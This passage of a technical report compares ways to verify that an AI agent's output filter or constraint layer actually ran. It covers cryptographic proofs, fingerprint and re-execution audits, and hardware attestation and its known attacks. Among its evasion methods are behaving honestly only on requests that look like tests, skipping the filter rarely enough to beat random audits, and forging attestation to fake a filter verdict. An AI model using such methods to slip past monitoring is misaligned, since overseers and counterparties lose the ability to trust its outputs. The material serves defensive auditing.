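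Delay is a bigger obstacle. With one message every 8.6 seconds, the supplier needs more than three minutes to collect 24, and the proofs then take almost two minutes. That wait is acceptable for a binding quote but not for a conversation. Data volume is another problem. If each proof is as large as FlashProve's, 10,000 of them total 188 gigabytes a day, compared with 65 megabytes of hardware reports.

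Checking time matters most in deciding whether to use a proof. FlashProve's checker takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one, while Llama Guard 3 classifies a message in under half a second. A buyer who has the text and the filter should therefore run the filter instead of checking a proof, ideally using an integer version that gives the same answer on every machine.

A proof is worth its cost when the buyer can't do that, for one of two reasons:

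- The filter is private. A company may keep its fraud filter secret so that fraudsters can't practise against it. The commitment then shows that every message met the same filter, but says nothing about its quality. The company could deal with this by proving the filter's verdicts on a public test set too. At the cheaper rate above, 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens would take about six hours and cost 16 dollars.
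- Part of the input is private. A travel agency's agent may send messages to hotels that its client must not read, because they mention other clients. The agency could give the client a cryptographic commitment to each message and a proof that the filter approved what is inside.

The proof can also help a supplier that runs its filter on an outside host. If the host proves each verdict, program f in the supplier's TEE can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the host to run the right model. A confidential GPU gives the supplier similar assurance with far less delay, but the buyer then has to trust NVIDIA.

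### The integer filter is a slightly different filter

A proof about the integer model does not directly prove anything about the original. Solberg compared the integer and original versions of Qwen2.5-32B, along with two 8-bit versions of the kind companies already use.

| Version | Picks the same next token as the 16-bit original | Multiple-choice questions right (MMLU) | School maths problems right (GSM8K) |
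|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer (SmoothQuant) | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Sable's version chose a different word at 13.7% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. FlashProve's model differed from its 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Many of these changes are harmless because several words often fit equally well.

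The multiple-choice test, where the loss was 1.4 points, is a better guide for a filter, which also picks one answer from a short list. Solberg also tested two Qwen3 models, which lost 1.4 and 1.6 points. In a test on earlier integer versions of these two, rounding changed more of their answers than of Qwen2.5's, mainly because the Qwen3 models were already less sure of their answers. Rounding would probably also change a filter's verdict mostly on borderline texts. Llama Guard 3 already misses 46% of unsafe texts, so rounding is likely to be a smaller problem than those misses. As with any compressed model, the buyer should ask for test scores of the version actually running.

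More precision is possible but slows the proof. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the numbers that control attention removed 37% of the gap in Solberg's measure of how well the model predicts text. The extra bits would increase proving time by an estimated 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

The supplier also has to decide which version of the filter runs in its constraint layer. If the original floating-point filter approves a message and the supplier proves the integer version afterwards, the two will sometimes disagree, and the supplier will have sent a message whose approval it can't prove. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that these failures also leak information about the model's hidden values, because those values affect whether a proof exists. An outsider who sends enough requests can learn about the values by noting which requests get no proof. Song proposes proving a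 sample of the floating-point computation, with a tolerance for rounding.

The problem is easier to solve for a filter, because the supplier can let the integer version make the decision. Every approved message then has a proof, and the supplier never sends the others. However, the integer version is slower. On a 4,096-token prompt, Solberg's integer software took 1.24 seconds to produce the first word, compared with 0.46 for the 8-bit floating-point version. Filters spend most of their time processing input, so the full slowdown would apply to them.

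Sable's integer function is also undefined for inputs that push a value out of its permitted range, and the prover cannot produce a proof for them. Solberg found no such input in about 3.4 million tokens of ordinary test text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. A constraint layer should treat this failure as a block.

### Long texts, late proofs and false inputs

FlashProve proves windows of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. A 1,000-token message would not fit once the supplier added the filter's instructions. Sable handles 16,384 tokens but ran out of GPU memory in a test with 32,768. Attestable's limit is also about 16,000. Long texts are hard to prove because each token attends to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the attention computation. The supplier could cut a long contract into pieces and prove a verdict for each, and the buyer could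 check that the pieces fit together. But the filter would then miss anything that is harmful only in combination with text from another piece.

A proof also doesn't show when the filter ran. According to Song, it shows that the prover has a valid computation, not which machine performed it or when. The supplier could send a message unchecked and run the filter only when a customer asks for proof. This doesn't harm a buyer who receives a price quote and waits for the proof before paying. But dangerous installation advice can cause harm as soon as someone follows it, so the buyer's software would have to hide each reply until it had received and verified the proof.

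The supplier can also run the filter privately on as many drafts as it likes and send the one that passes, along with a genuine verdict. A proof for one message does not show that the filter ran on the others.

A proof also doesn't show that its inputs are true. Under the earlier rule "never quote less than 10% above cost", the supplier could commit to a cost of 70 dollars and prove, with little computation and without revealing that cost, that its quote of 100 dollars is at least 77. If the part costs 95 dollars to make, the rule should have blocked the quote, but the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the statement being proved would have to include a signature on the cost from someone who knows it, such as the accountant who audits the supplier's books.

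## Use cheaper checks that sample or repeat the computation

By the estimates above, a GPU needs at least 4.5 seconds to prove one verdict from a filter the size of Llama Guard 3, while the filter takes less than half a second to reach that verdict. An auditor who can accept less than certainty can use less computation by rerunning the filter on a random sample of messages, or by having the operator record each run and then inspecting a few random steps.

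Rerunning a chatbot to check its reply takes less compute than generating the reply. The model writes one token at a time, but a checker can feed in the finished reply all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this processes three to five times as many tokens per second. A filter gains almost nothing from this, because it reads a long text and writes one word. Checking a verdict therefore takes about as much compute as producing it, so the auditor saves money only by checking fewer verdicts.

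### Rerun the model and allow for noise

Two runs of the same model can give different results because of the rounding differences described earlier, even when the operator is honest. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, although the model always picked its most likely word. A checker therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept.

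One approach compares the model's internal values instead of its words. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, fits a polynomial through their positions and values, and sends the coefficients as a fingerprint. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the activations. The checker runs the same model on the same text and tests whether the polynomial gives nearly the same values. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

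Karvonen and colleagues report, however, that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes, such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. When they fitted a threshold to each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints did detect 4-bit quantization from a few tokens, so the weakness seems to be in the threshold. To make their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, they multiply the activations by a random matrix to get a short list of numbers. The checker then measures the distance between its list and the provider's. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% fewer bytes than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

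Their other method, Token-DiFR, needs no fingerprint because it uses only the words the model produced. Most language models choose a word by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same noise:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for word i, gᵢ is the noise and T is the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts. The checker calculates δ, the total for its own top word minus the total for the word the provider reported. This difference is 0 if they chose the same word and small if their words' totals were nearly tied. A large δ suggests that the provider ran something else. A filter that always gives its most likely verdict has T = 0, so the checker doesn't need a seed.

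Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that text from an altered model looks more suspicious than text from an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows how well each method detected 4-bit quantization in Qwen3-30B, the hardest of their three models.

| Tokens checked | Token-DiFR (words only) | Activation-DiFR (fingerprints) |
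|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.991 |
| 2 | – | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 0.707 | – |
| 100 | 0.978 | – |
| 300 | 0.999 | – |

A single verdict is therefore almost no evidence of whether a host ran the full filter or a compressed one. An auditor who checks 100 one-word verdicts a day would take three days to collect 300 tokens, and would probably need more than that because verdicts are easier to predict than ordinary text. With fingerprints, a handful of verdicts is enough.

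The researchers also tested five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. Two matched the number formats they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, and two of those were using an older prompt template. A buyer should expect the same with filters. A high score may mean only that the host wraps each text in different instructions, but those instructions can still change the verdict, so the buyer should ask about them.

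All these methods require the checker to have the model's weights. A fingerprint shows only that the activations fit the text, so a provider could write a reply by hand and calculate a perfect fingerprint for it. This is a problem for a chatbot but not for a filter, because the checker's own run shows what the filter's verdict should have been.

### Check a run without holding the weights

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe a check for which the client holds only a cryptographic commitment to the weights. It works on the activation of each neuron in the network:

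aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

The neuron multiplies the activation aᵢ of each neuron that feeds into it by the weight wᵢⱼ, adds the products and applies a fixed function φ to the sum.

1. The server runs the model and commits to the whole list of activations.
2. The client picks a random output neuron, then a random neuron that feeds into it, and so on back to the input.
3. For each neuron on this path, the server reveals the activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them, and shows that they match the two commitments.
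4. The client recalculates each neuron on the path and rejects the answer if one doesn't fit.

Checking a few neurons picked at random from the whole network works less well. Two models often agree in their early layers and differ in the late ones, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass.

For Llama-2-7B on the same computer, the server needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. The client took 12 milliseconds to check the answer, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. But the client received about 3.4 megabytes of data, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, because the data includes the weights along the path.

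This faster check gives a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call "other-model soundness": the client will probably notice if the server ran a substantially different model and committed to that model's real activations. They compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5%, and measured differences in every block of the network, from 0.013 in the first to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge activations that would support a false answer. All of these attacks failed, but the most effective got within 0.031 of the genuine values, so a client that tolerates rounding errors must keep its tolerance well below that.

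A cleverer cheat could alter a single neuron. If the widest layer has N neurons, one random path has only a 1/N chance of finding the altered one. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the client would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of finding it, or nearly 10 gigabytes of data if each path takes 3.4 megabytes. The researchers say their analysis extends to full protection for classifiers with two possible answers, because a cheat can only flip the answer. That should not reassure a buyer much, since the 1/N limit still applies and changing one neuron near the output might be enough to turn "unsafe" into "safe".

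The client also has to be online to choose the path after the server has committed. A secure version that produces a file for later checking, like the proofs in the previous section, remains an open problem. Every check also reveals some weights, so an operator with a private filter would gradually disclose it.

Other methods let a client check a model that it can't run itself. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the server does the matrix multiplications, and the client does everything else and checks the server's results with a version of an old technique. Suppose the server claims that the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns the input (5, 6) into (17, 39). The client picks random numbers, say 2 and 1, and uses them to combine the rows into (5, 8). The claim passes because 5 × 5 + 8 × 6 = 73 and 2 × 17 + 1 × 39 = 73. If the server had answered (17, 40), the second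 sum would be 74 instead of 73. Combining all the rows would take as long as doing the multiplication, so the client uses a public, encoded copy of the matrix, prepared in advance, in which a few random rows almost always expose an error.

The server does almost no extra work, but the client must store a lot of prepared data. With this method, an ordinary laptop generated text with a 32-billion-parameter model at least 81 times faster than it could alone. The first word arrived only about twice as fast, and that speedup matters more for a filter.

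*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that hides test tokens in the request. The user inserts three at random positions and compares the model's scores for them with a table that a trusted party calculated in advance. In the paper's tests, GPU noise changed these scores by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of extra training changed them by at least 471. The host must not know which tokens are the test, so the method needs either encryption or two companies that process the request jointly without colluding. With two such companies, Llama-2-7B took 22 seconds to produce one token, which is about 15 times faster than zkLLM but far too slow for checking every message.

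### Settle disputes by re-execution

If two parties run the same filter on the same text and report different verdicts, a referee can find out who is wrong without rerunning the whole filter. In a procedure described by Anchuri and colleagues, each party commits to a list of its activations in a fixed order, where each entry includes a running hash of all the earlier ones. The referee compares the two entries at the midpoint. If they match, the first disagreement is in the second half. Otherwise it is at the midpoint or earlier. The referee keeps halving the range until it finds the first activation that differs, then computes that one activation itself. A list of a billion activations takes 30 rounds.

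The referee needs only a commitment to the weights, but both parties must hold the full weights, and at least one of them must be honest. Some blockchain networks, including Arbitrum, settle disputes this way. They accept results by default and investigate only if someone objects.

The computation must also give exactly the same numbers on both machines. If two honest parties' GPUs round a sum differently, the procedure will wrongly identify one of them as cheating. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* addresses this problem for disputes about model training by controlling the differences between the trainer's and auditor's GPUs. For a filter, the integer version described in the previous section avoids the problem.

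### Verdicts near the cut-off

Suppose a constraint layer blocks any text that its filter rates as more than 20% likely to be unsafe. The supplier's GPU calculates 19.9%, so the supplier releases the message, but the buyer's GPU calculates 20.1%. The buyer could conclude that the supplier skipped the filter, although both ran it correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model the size of Llama Guard 3, on several types of hardware and software, and their data suggest how much difference to allow. In each honest set-up, no more than about one token in 1,000 had a δ above 0.15. For a filter, a gap of 0.15 is the difference between a 20% chance and a 22.5% chance, so an auditor could ignore any message it scores below 22.5%. These figures come from ordinary chat text, so an auditor should repeat the measurement on the filter's verdicts.

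A supplier can use the same figures to protect itself. If it promises a limit of 20% but blocks everything above 17.7%, an auditor's score will rarely exceed 20% by accident. The supplier will block a few harmless messages but have far fewer disputes.

### Which checks suit which filter

These checks work well for a public filter such as Llama Guard 3, because the counterparty can download the weights and run the filter on its own messages. The counterparty has fewer options when the filter is private.

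| Method | What the checker must hold | Use with a private filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR) | The weights and the text | Only by an auditor who gets the weights |
| Comparing outputs (Token-DiFR) | The weights, the text and any random seed | Only by an auditor who gets the weights |
| Sampled openings | A commitment to the weights | Possible, but each check reveals some weights |
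| Maverick | Data prepared from public weights | No |
| Refereed dispute | A commitment for the referee, the weights for both parties | Only if a second party gets the weights |

A fingerprint is useful even when the checker can rerun the filter, because a rerun shows only what the verdict should have been, not whether the supplier ran the filter. If the supplier skips the filter on a harmless message, the rerun still returns "safe" and the checker doesn't notice. A fingerprint sent with each message lets the checker detect this, because the supplier can't calculate it without running the genuine filter.

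### How often a random check catches a cheat

Suppose the supplier skips the filter on 1% of its messages and an auditor checks a random 1%. The chance that a given message is in both groups is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the chance of catching at least one skipped message out of n is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This assumes that the auditor recognises every skipped message, as it can with fingerprints. Without fingerprints, the auditor catches only the skipped messages that the filter would have blocked, which the last column assumes are one in ten.

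| Messages | Skipped | Checked | Caught, with fingerprints | Caught, without fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

At 10,000 messages a day, the auditor would rerun the filter 100 times, which takes about 42 seconds of computing. Checking 3% of messages would raise the chance of catching the cheat within a day to 95%.

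Repeated checks can also lead to false accusations. If noise causes one false alarm in every 1,000 checks on average, an honest supplier has a 63% chance of at least one when the auditor checks 1,000 of its 100,000 messages. The auditor should therefore rerun a suspicious message on several machines before accusing anyone.

Random checks work badly against rare cheating. A supplier that skips the filter on just one message has a 1% chance of being caught, however many messages it sends. To make cheating unprofitable, the fine would have to be more than 100 times what the supplier gains from that message. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a reasoning model partly on untrusted people's computers, used this kind of incentive with TOPLOC. It rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work, and the computers' owners didn't know which batches would be checked. This works against a host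 that hopes to save a little money on every request, but not against a supplier that wants to get one very profitable message past its filter.

The sample also has to come from real messages. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a supplier could run the right model only for requests that look like tests. The supplier should therefore commit to a list of all its messages and their fingerprints before the auditor chooses which to check. Even then, the auditor cannot check a message that the supplier leaves off the list.

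## Judge whether the hardware's word can be trusted

Every check on a hardware report assumes that the machine's owner cannot get the key that signs the report. Intel and AMD promise this only against software attacks. Their chips encrypt memory, so a thief who removes a memory module can't read its contents later. But *Proof of Cloud* points out that neither company promises protection against an attacker who fits a device between the processor and its memory while the server is running.

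The exclusion makes sense for the customers that chip makers had in mind. A hospital that rents a server wants to keep its records from the host, and the host keeps its buildings locked and has a reputation to protect. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. If the parts supplier buys its own server, it both runs the chip and makes the promise. It then has a motive to cheat, a machine it can open and as much time as it needs.

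*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mismatch in products already in use. Many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator, but server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security. Some blockchain networks let any machine with a valid report join, wherever it is.

### What a stolen signing key allows

A report from version 3 has the form σ = (m, d, Sign_K(m, d)). A supplier that obtains K can forge one on a laptop. It copies the published hash of version 3 into m, computes d by hashing the buyer's nonce with any request and any reply, and signs both. The certificates lead to the right root key, the nonce is fresh and both hashes match, even if no constraint layer ran.

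*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes a test in which a forged Intel report passed at the highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense. Forged reports keep working until someone discovers that the signing key was stolen, the chip maker revokes the machine's certificate, and the buyer downloads the updated revocation list.

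A forged report does the most harm when the counterparty can't rerun the rule, as with a promise to give each customer the month's lowest price. Suppose the supplier sells to one customer at 100 dollars and quotes another 120, with a forged report that the rule approved the quote. The second customer can't see the lower price. The supplier gains 20 dollars a part, so 50 parts would pay for 1,000 dollars of equipment, and every attack below needs less than that.

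Forging the report on a registered key does even more damage, because customers check that report once and then trust every signature made with the key. If the supplier creates the key pair on its laptop and forges the report, it can sign anything for the rest of the month, so the evidence for coverage fails too.

An owner can also cheat without K, by copying f's own signing key out of memory or by changing the program while it runs. The hardware report is still genuine, because m describes the program as the TEE loaded it.

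### Attacks that need physical access

Researchers published four such attacks between September 2025 and September 2026. In the table, SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory. The Battering RAM entry comes from The Hacker News (2025), the attack times from the Ritual employee's post, and the DDRop entry from *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

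| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it yields | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Access to the motherboard and a 50-dollar device | Power to corrupt protected memory or restore its old contents | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| WireTap (September 2025) | Physical access, equipment under 1,000 dollars and under 45 minutes | A key that signs SGX reports | Intel SGX with DDR4 |
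| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access, equipment under 1,000 dollars and about 15 minutes | The key behind Intel's reports, and keys in use inside AMD virtual machines | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server and a low-cost device that takes minutes to fit | Old memory contents that the processor accepts as new, and forged TDX reports | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |

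Before TEE.fail, the published estimate for this kind of equipment was about 170,000 dollars. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines, so checking the firmware version would not protect a buyer from this attack.

The weakness comes from a design choice to have these servers always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier version for personal computers avoided this but protected only 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing chips with an update, so servers that firms buy today will stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

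DDRop exploits a different gap. The processor can confirm that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is current. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. A constraint layer's running total is the obvious target. If a payments assistant may send each recipient at most 500 dollars a day, and the memory loses each update to the total, the layer could keep approving 500-dollar payments to the same recipient, even though its code is correct and its report genuine.

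In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation while running their programs outside any TEE, by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They could do this without breaking the GPU because they could forge the Intel report that shows which machine a GPU report belongs to. A supplier could use the same method to claim that Llama Guard 3 ran on a confidential GPU when no filter ran.

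On AMD's Zen 5 chips, researchers extracted signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software inside a protected virtual machine. A session key in f's memory is the same kind of target, so a report for each message is safer on AMD hardware.

Intel's advisory *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6, and says that Intel still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's advisory *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack of the same type as Battering RAM.

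AMD sometimes fixes flaws it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a way for someone with physical access to run code on the chip's security processor. The company released updates for most of its server chips in late 2025, before it published the flaw. A firmware update can fix a bug like that one, but it can't change how the chip encrypts memory.

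### Stealing AMD's root secret without a device

AMD designed its report keys to survive a break of old firmware. In simplified form, each chip contains a secret S₂₅₅ and calculates a chain of hashes from it:

Sᵥ₋₁ = Hash(Sᵥ)

Firmware version v receives Sᵥ, and the chip derives that version's signing key from it. Version 10 can hash S₁₀ to get S₉ and the values for earlier versions, but it can't reverse the hash to find S₁₁. If someone breaks version 10, buyers can insist on version 11.

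In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the starting secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. Anyone who holds that secret can calculate the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet, so requiring the newest firmware does not protect a buyer from this attack. The attacker needs full control of the server's software, including the ability to replace its firmware, but doesn't need to open the case. A supplier that owns the server has that control. Shen and Qin carried out the attack on an EPYC 7413 and published their code.

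The attack has two stages, and AMD disputes that it matters. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021, and says modern firmware prevents it. The second stage extracts the secret, and Shen and Qin reproduce AMD's reply that no action is necessary because this stage depends on the first.

Shen and Qin answer that an owner can reinstall the old firmware, and that nobody can change the start-up code built into the chip. Their argument is stronger, because SEV-SNP assumes that the host may be hostile, and AMD introduced the hash chain so that a break of old firmware would not endanger reports from new firmware. The exclusion of physical attacks doesn't help AMD either, because the attack uses only software.

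The result covers only Milan chips. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra check that blocks the first stage. A buyer should refuse reports from Milan chips that the supplier owns, whatever firmware version the reports show.

### Attacks by whoever runs the host software

Other attacks on AMD chips in 2026 also need no device, only control of the software that manages the server.

StackWarp is the most direct threat to a constraint layer. The German information security research centre CISPA says an attacker can use it to change the values that a program's functions return and to skip the program's security checks. The price rule returns its verdict this way, so a hostile host could in principle change "block" to "allow" after the rule had checked an 85-dollar quote, and the TEE would still sign a genuine report with the correct m. StackWarp affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 chips when hyperthreading,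 which lets two tasks share one processor core, is on.

The Fabricked attack lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports, and it succeeded every time in its researchers' tests, according to Tom's Hardware. *Staleus* (2026) describes a way to read and write memory inside a virtual machine that has passed attestation. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that lets a hostile host change a virtual machine's memory or forge a valid report.

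Unlike the attacks on memory encryption, these have fixes. Shen and Qin report that AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers for flaws of this kind, so a buyer can require the updated versions. The fixes take time to reach servers. AMD's firmware for Mior dates from 12 August 2026, but the company planned to give server makers a further part of the fix only in December (The Hacker News, 2026). Each server's owner then has to install it. A buyer that never raises its minimum firmware version will accept reports that a hostile host can forge.

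### Rent the machine from a host with no stake

The simplest defence is to run the agent on a machine the supplier doesn't physically control. If the supplier rents a virtual machine from a large cloud company, it can't attach a device to the memory or control the host software. The cloud company could do both, but it has little to gain. *Proof of Cloud* treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, arguing that it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own servers than it could earn.

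This argument applies better to the company than to each employee. According to the Ritual employee's post, the armed guards and biometric locks at large data centres are all that protect the keys from a 15-minute attack. KU Leuven (2025), the university where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says that maintenance staff could carry out that attack without leaving a trace. A supplier would have to find and bribe such a person, which is much harder than opening its own server and creates a witness.

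Some hosts rent out whole servers and let the customer install the software that manages virtual machines. A supplier who rents one could try the same software-only attacks as a hostile host. The buyer should therefore insist on an ordinary virtual machine or on evidence about the host software.

A buyer also needs proof that the machine really belongs to the host. The Ritual employee compared what the hosts sign.

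| Host | Signed evidence that the machine is the host's | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Yes, the report itself | No memory encryption, so no protection from Amazon staff with physical access |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through a separate certificate chain | The chip's report measures Microsoft's software, so the buyer must check a second chain to learn about the customer's |
| Google Cloud (TDX and SEV-SNP) | No | Anyone can run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looks the same |
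| OVH and OpenMetal | No | A report from one of their servers looks the same as one from a garage |

Google was reportedly working on such a link when the post appeared, and it already signs evidence for a more restricted service that runs packaged programs.

Nitro's weakness matters less for the supplier's promise, because the buyer is worried about the supplier, who can't enter Amazon's buildings or sign with Amazon's key. This doesn't hold when the host is itself the operator.

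Governments can also compel a host to help them. According to the post, US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the company to tell its customer. This hardly matters in a deal over machine parts, but it could be decisive if the counterparty is a foreign government.

### Prove that the machine is in a known data centre

*Proof of Cloud* describes a way for a program to show that it runs in a particular company's data centre. It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a machine starts. The host issues the TPM's certificate.

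1. The virtual machine starts, and both Intel's TDX registers and the TPM, or a software version of it, record hashes of the same start-up software.
2. The program asks for a signed report from each.
3. The program or the buyer compares the recorded hashes.
4. If they match, the buyer concludes that both reports describe one machine, and that the machine belongs to the host.

A supplier could run f in its basement and borrow a TPM report from a server it rents, which *Proof of Cloud* calls a "mix-and-match" attack. A simple attempt fails because the hashes differ. If the supplier rents a whole server, the design also ties the TPM's key to the software that manages the virtual machines, so a buyer can reject a server on which the supplier has altered that software.

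The paper's security proof assumes that nobody can forge hardware signatures, but TEE.fail makes this possible. A supplier with a stolen Intel key could forge a report whose hashes matched the TPM's, so the buyer would also have to check which processor signed the report. The design doesn't yet work on AMD chips, because they lack registers that record software after launch. Sakurai cites measurements of about 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM report, which is acceptable once per session key but slow for every message.

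In a separate project, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, members inspect a server in person and vouch that it is under a particular provider's control. According to the Ritual employee, these inspections were the only part of the scheme in operation when the post appeared, and the public register could not yet be searched. A visit shows only where the server was that day. If a dishonest owner moved it the next week, detecting the move would require the continuous monitoring that the project plans.

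### Certify the processor itself

In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, a host issues certificates that vouch for each processor it manages, and these still work after a key theft. Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the processor it came from, so a key taken from a processor in the supplier's basement can't produce a report with the identifier of a processor Amazon has vouched for. The same should hold for a secret stolen from an AMD Milan chip, because each chip has its own.

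The method works for Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although Sakurai had to emulate the Arm hardware. The chip makers' own versions are narrower. AMD lets registered cloud companies sign with keys that identify the company, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner vouch for its Intel machines. Intel had not released the tools for this when the Ritual employee wrote, but Sakurai reports that it now ships them.

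Sakurai assumes that attackers have no physical access to the certifying organisation's machines. That assumption fails when a supplier certifies machines on its own premises, so the buyer should keep a short list of hosts it accepts.

Someone may also have stolen a processor's key before the host bought it, or the host may later sell the processor to a dishonest owner while its certificate is still valid. Intel offers a factory reset that gives the machine a new identity, so reports forged under the old one no longer match any current endorsement. A careful host would reset each machine when it arrives and withdraw its certificate when it leaves.

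### Ask for reports from two vendors

Two attestation reports are stronger than one only if an attacker can't produce both by stealing a single key. TEE.fail showed that a joint report on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU doesn't meet this condition.

Using separate Intel and AMD machines works better. The supplier could run version 3 on one of each, and customers could accept a quote only if both machines have signed it. But a supplier that owns both machines can choose the weakest model from each vendor. It could forge Intel's report with the TEE.fail method and AMD's with a second-hand Milan server. Requiring both signatures means cheating takes more money and skill, but doesn't prevent it.

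The defence becomes much stronger if two unrelated hosts own the machines. If the chance of corrupting someone at each host were 1 in 100, and the two were independent, the chance of corrupting both would be 1 in 10,000. The Ritual employee notes that more operators make it easier to detect a wrong result but harder to keep a secret. The supplier can avoid that trade-off because only the constraint layer has to run on both hosts. Its private agent can stay with one host, while the other receives the finished quote, applies the price rule and adds a signature. This would roughly double the server cost of 4.61 dollars a day.

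### Limit how long a stolen key works

Short-lived keys help against a thief who has access only once, such as a visiting technician. If f replaces its session key every hour, a copied key is useless within the hour. Short-lived keys do little against an owner, who can leave the device in place and copy each new key. A firmware update doesn't help on Milan either, because the owner can calculate the next key from the secret they already hold. A fresh nonce doesn't stop a forger, who can sign it on request.

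Revocation has the same weakness, because somebody has to notice the theft first. The supplier won't report itself, and the forged reports look genuine. Customers can sometimes expose the forgery by comparing reports. If one customer holds a valid report for a quote of 100 dollars and another holds a later one for 120, the lowest-price rule can't have approved both, so either the code is faulty or someone has defeated the hardware.

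The customers could then ask the chip maker to withdraw the certificate, but neither Intel's nor AMD's advisory on TEE.fail mentions doing so. If the machine belongs to a host that uses TEE Anchor, the host's own list is quicker, and checking it adds less than a millisecond. A supplier that owns its hardware can still buy another server.

Revocation also casts doubt on earlier quotes. A dated record may show that a quote arrived on 5 March with a valid report, but if nobody knows when the theft happened, that report may have been forged. The buyer should then treat every quote from that machine as unproven, along with every quote under a session key that the machine certified.

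### If the signatures or hashes themselves failed

All these attacks steal keys or interfere with the machine, and none breaks the signature or hash algorithms. AMD's chips sign reports with ECDSA, a widely used signature method, and derive their keys by hashing. If someone found a practical way to forge ECDSA signatures, anyone could produce an AMD report without touching a server. Certificates and revocation lists signed with ECDSA could be forged too.

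A weakness in the hash could also let the supplier publish a program with the price rule and run one without it. The supplier writes its own software, so it would only need to find two such programs with the same measurement. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip, but the systems described earlier also rely on hashes.
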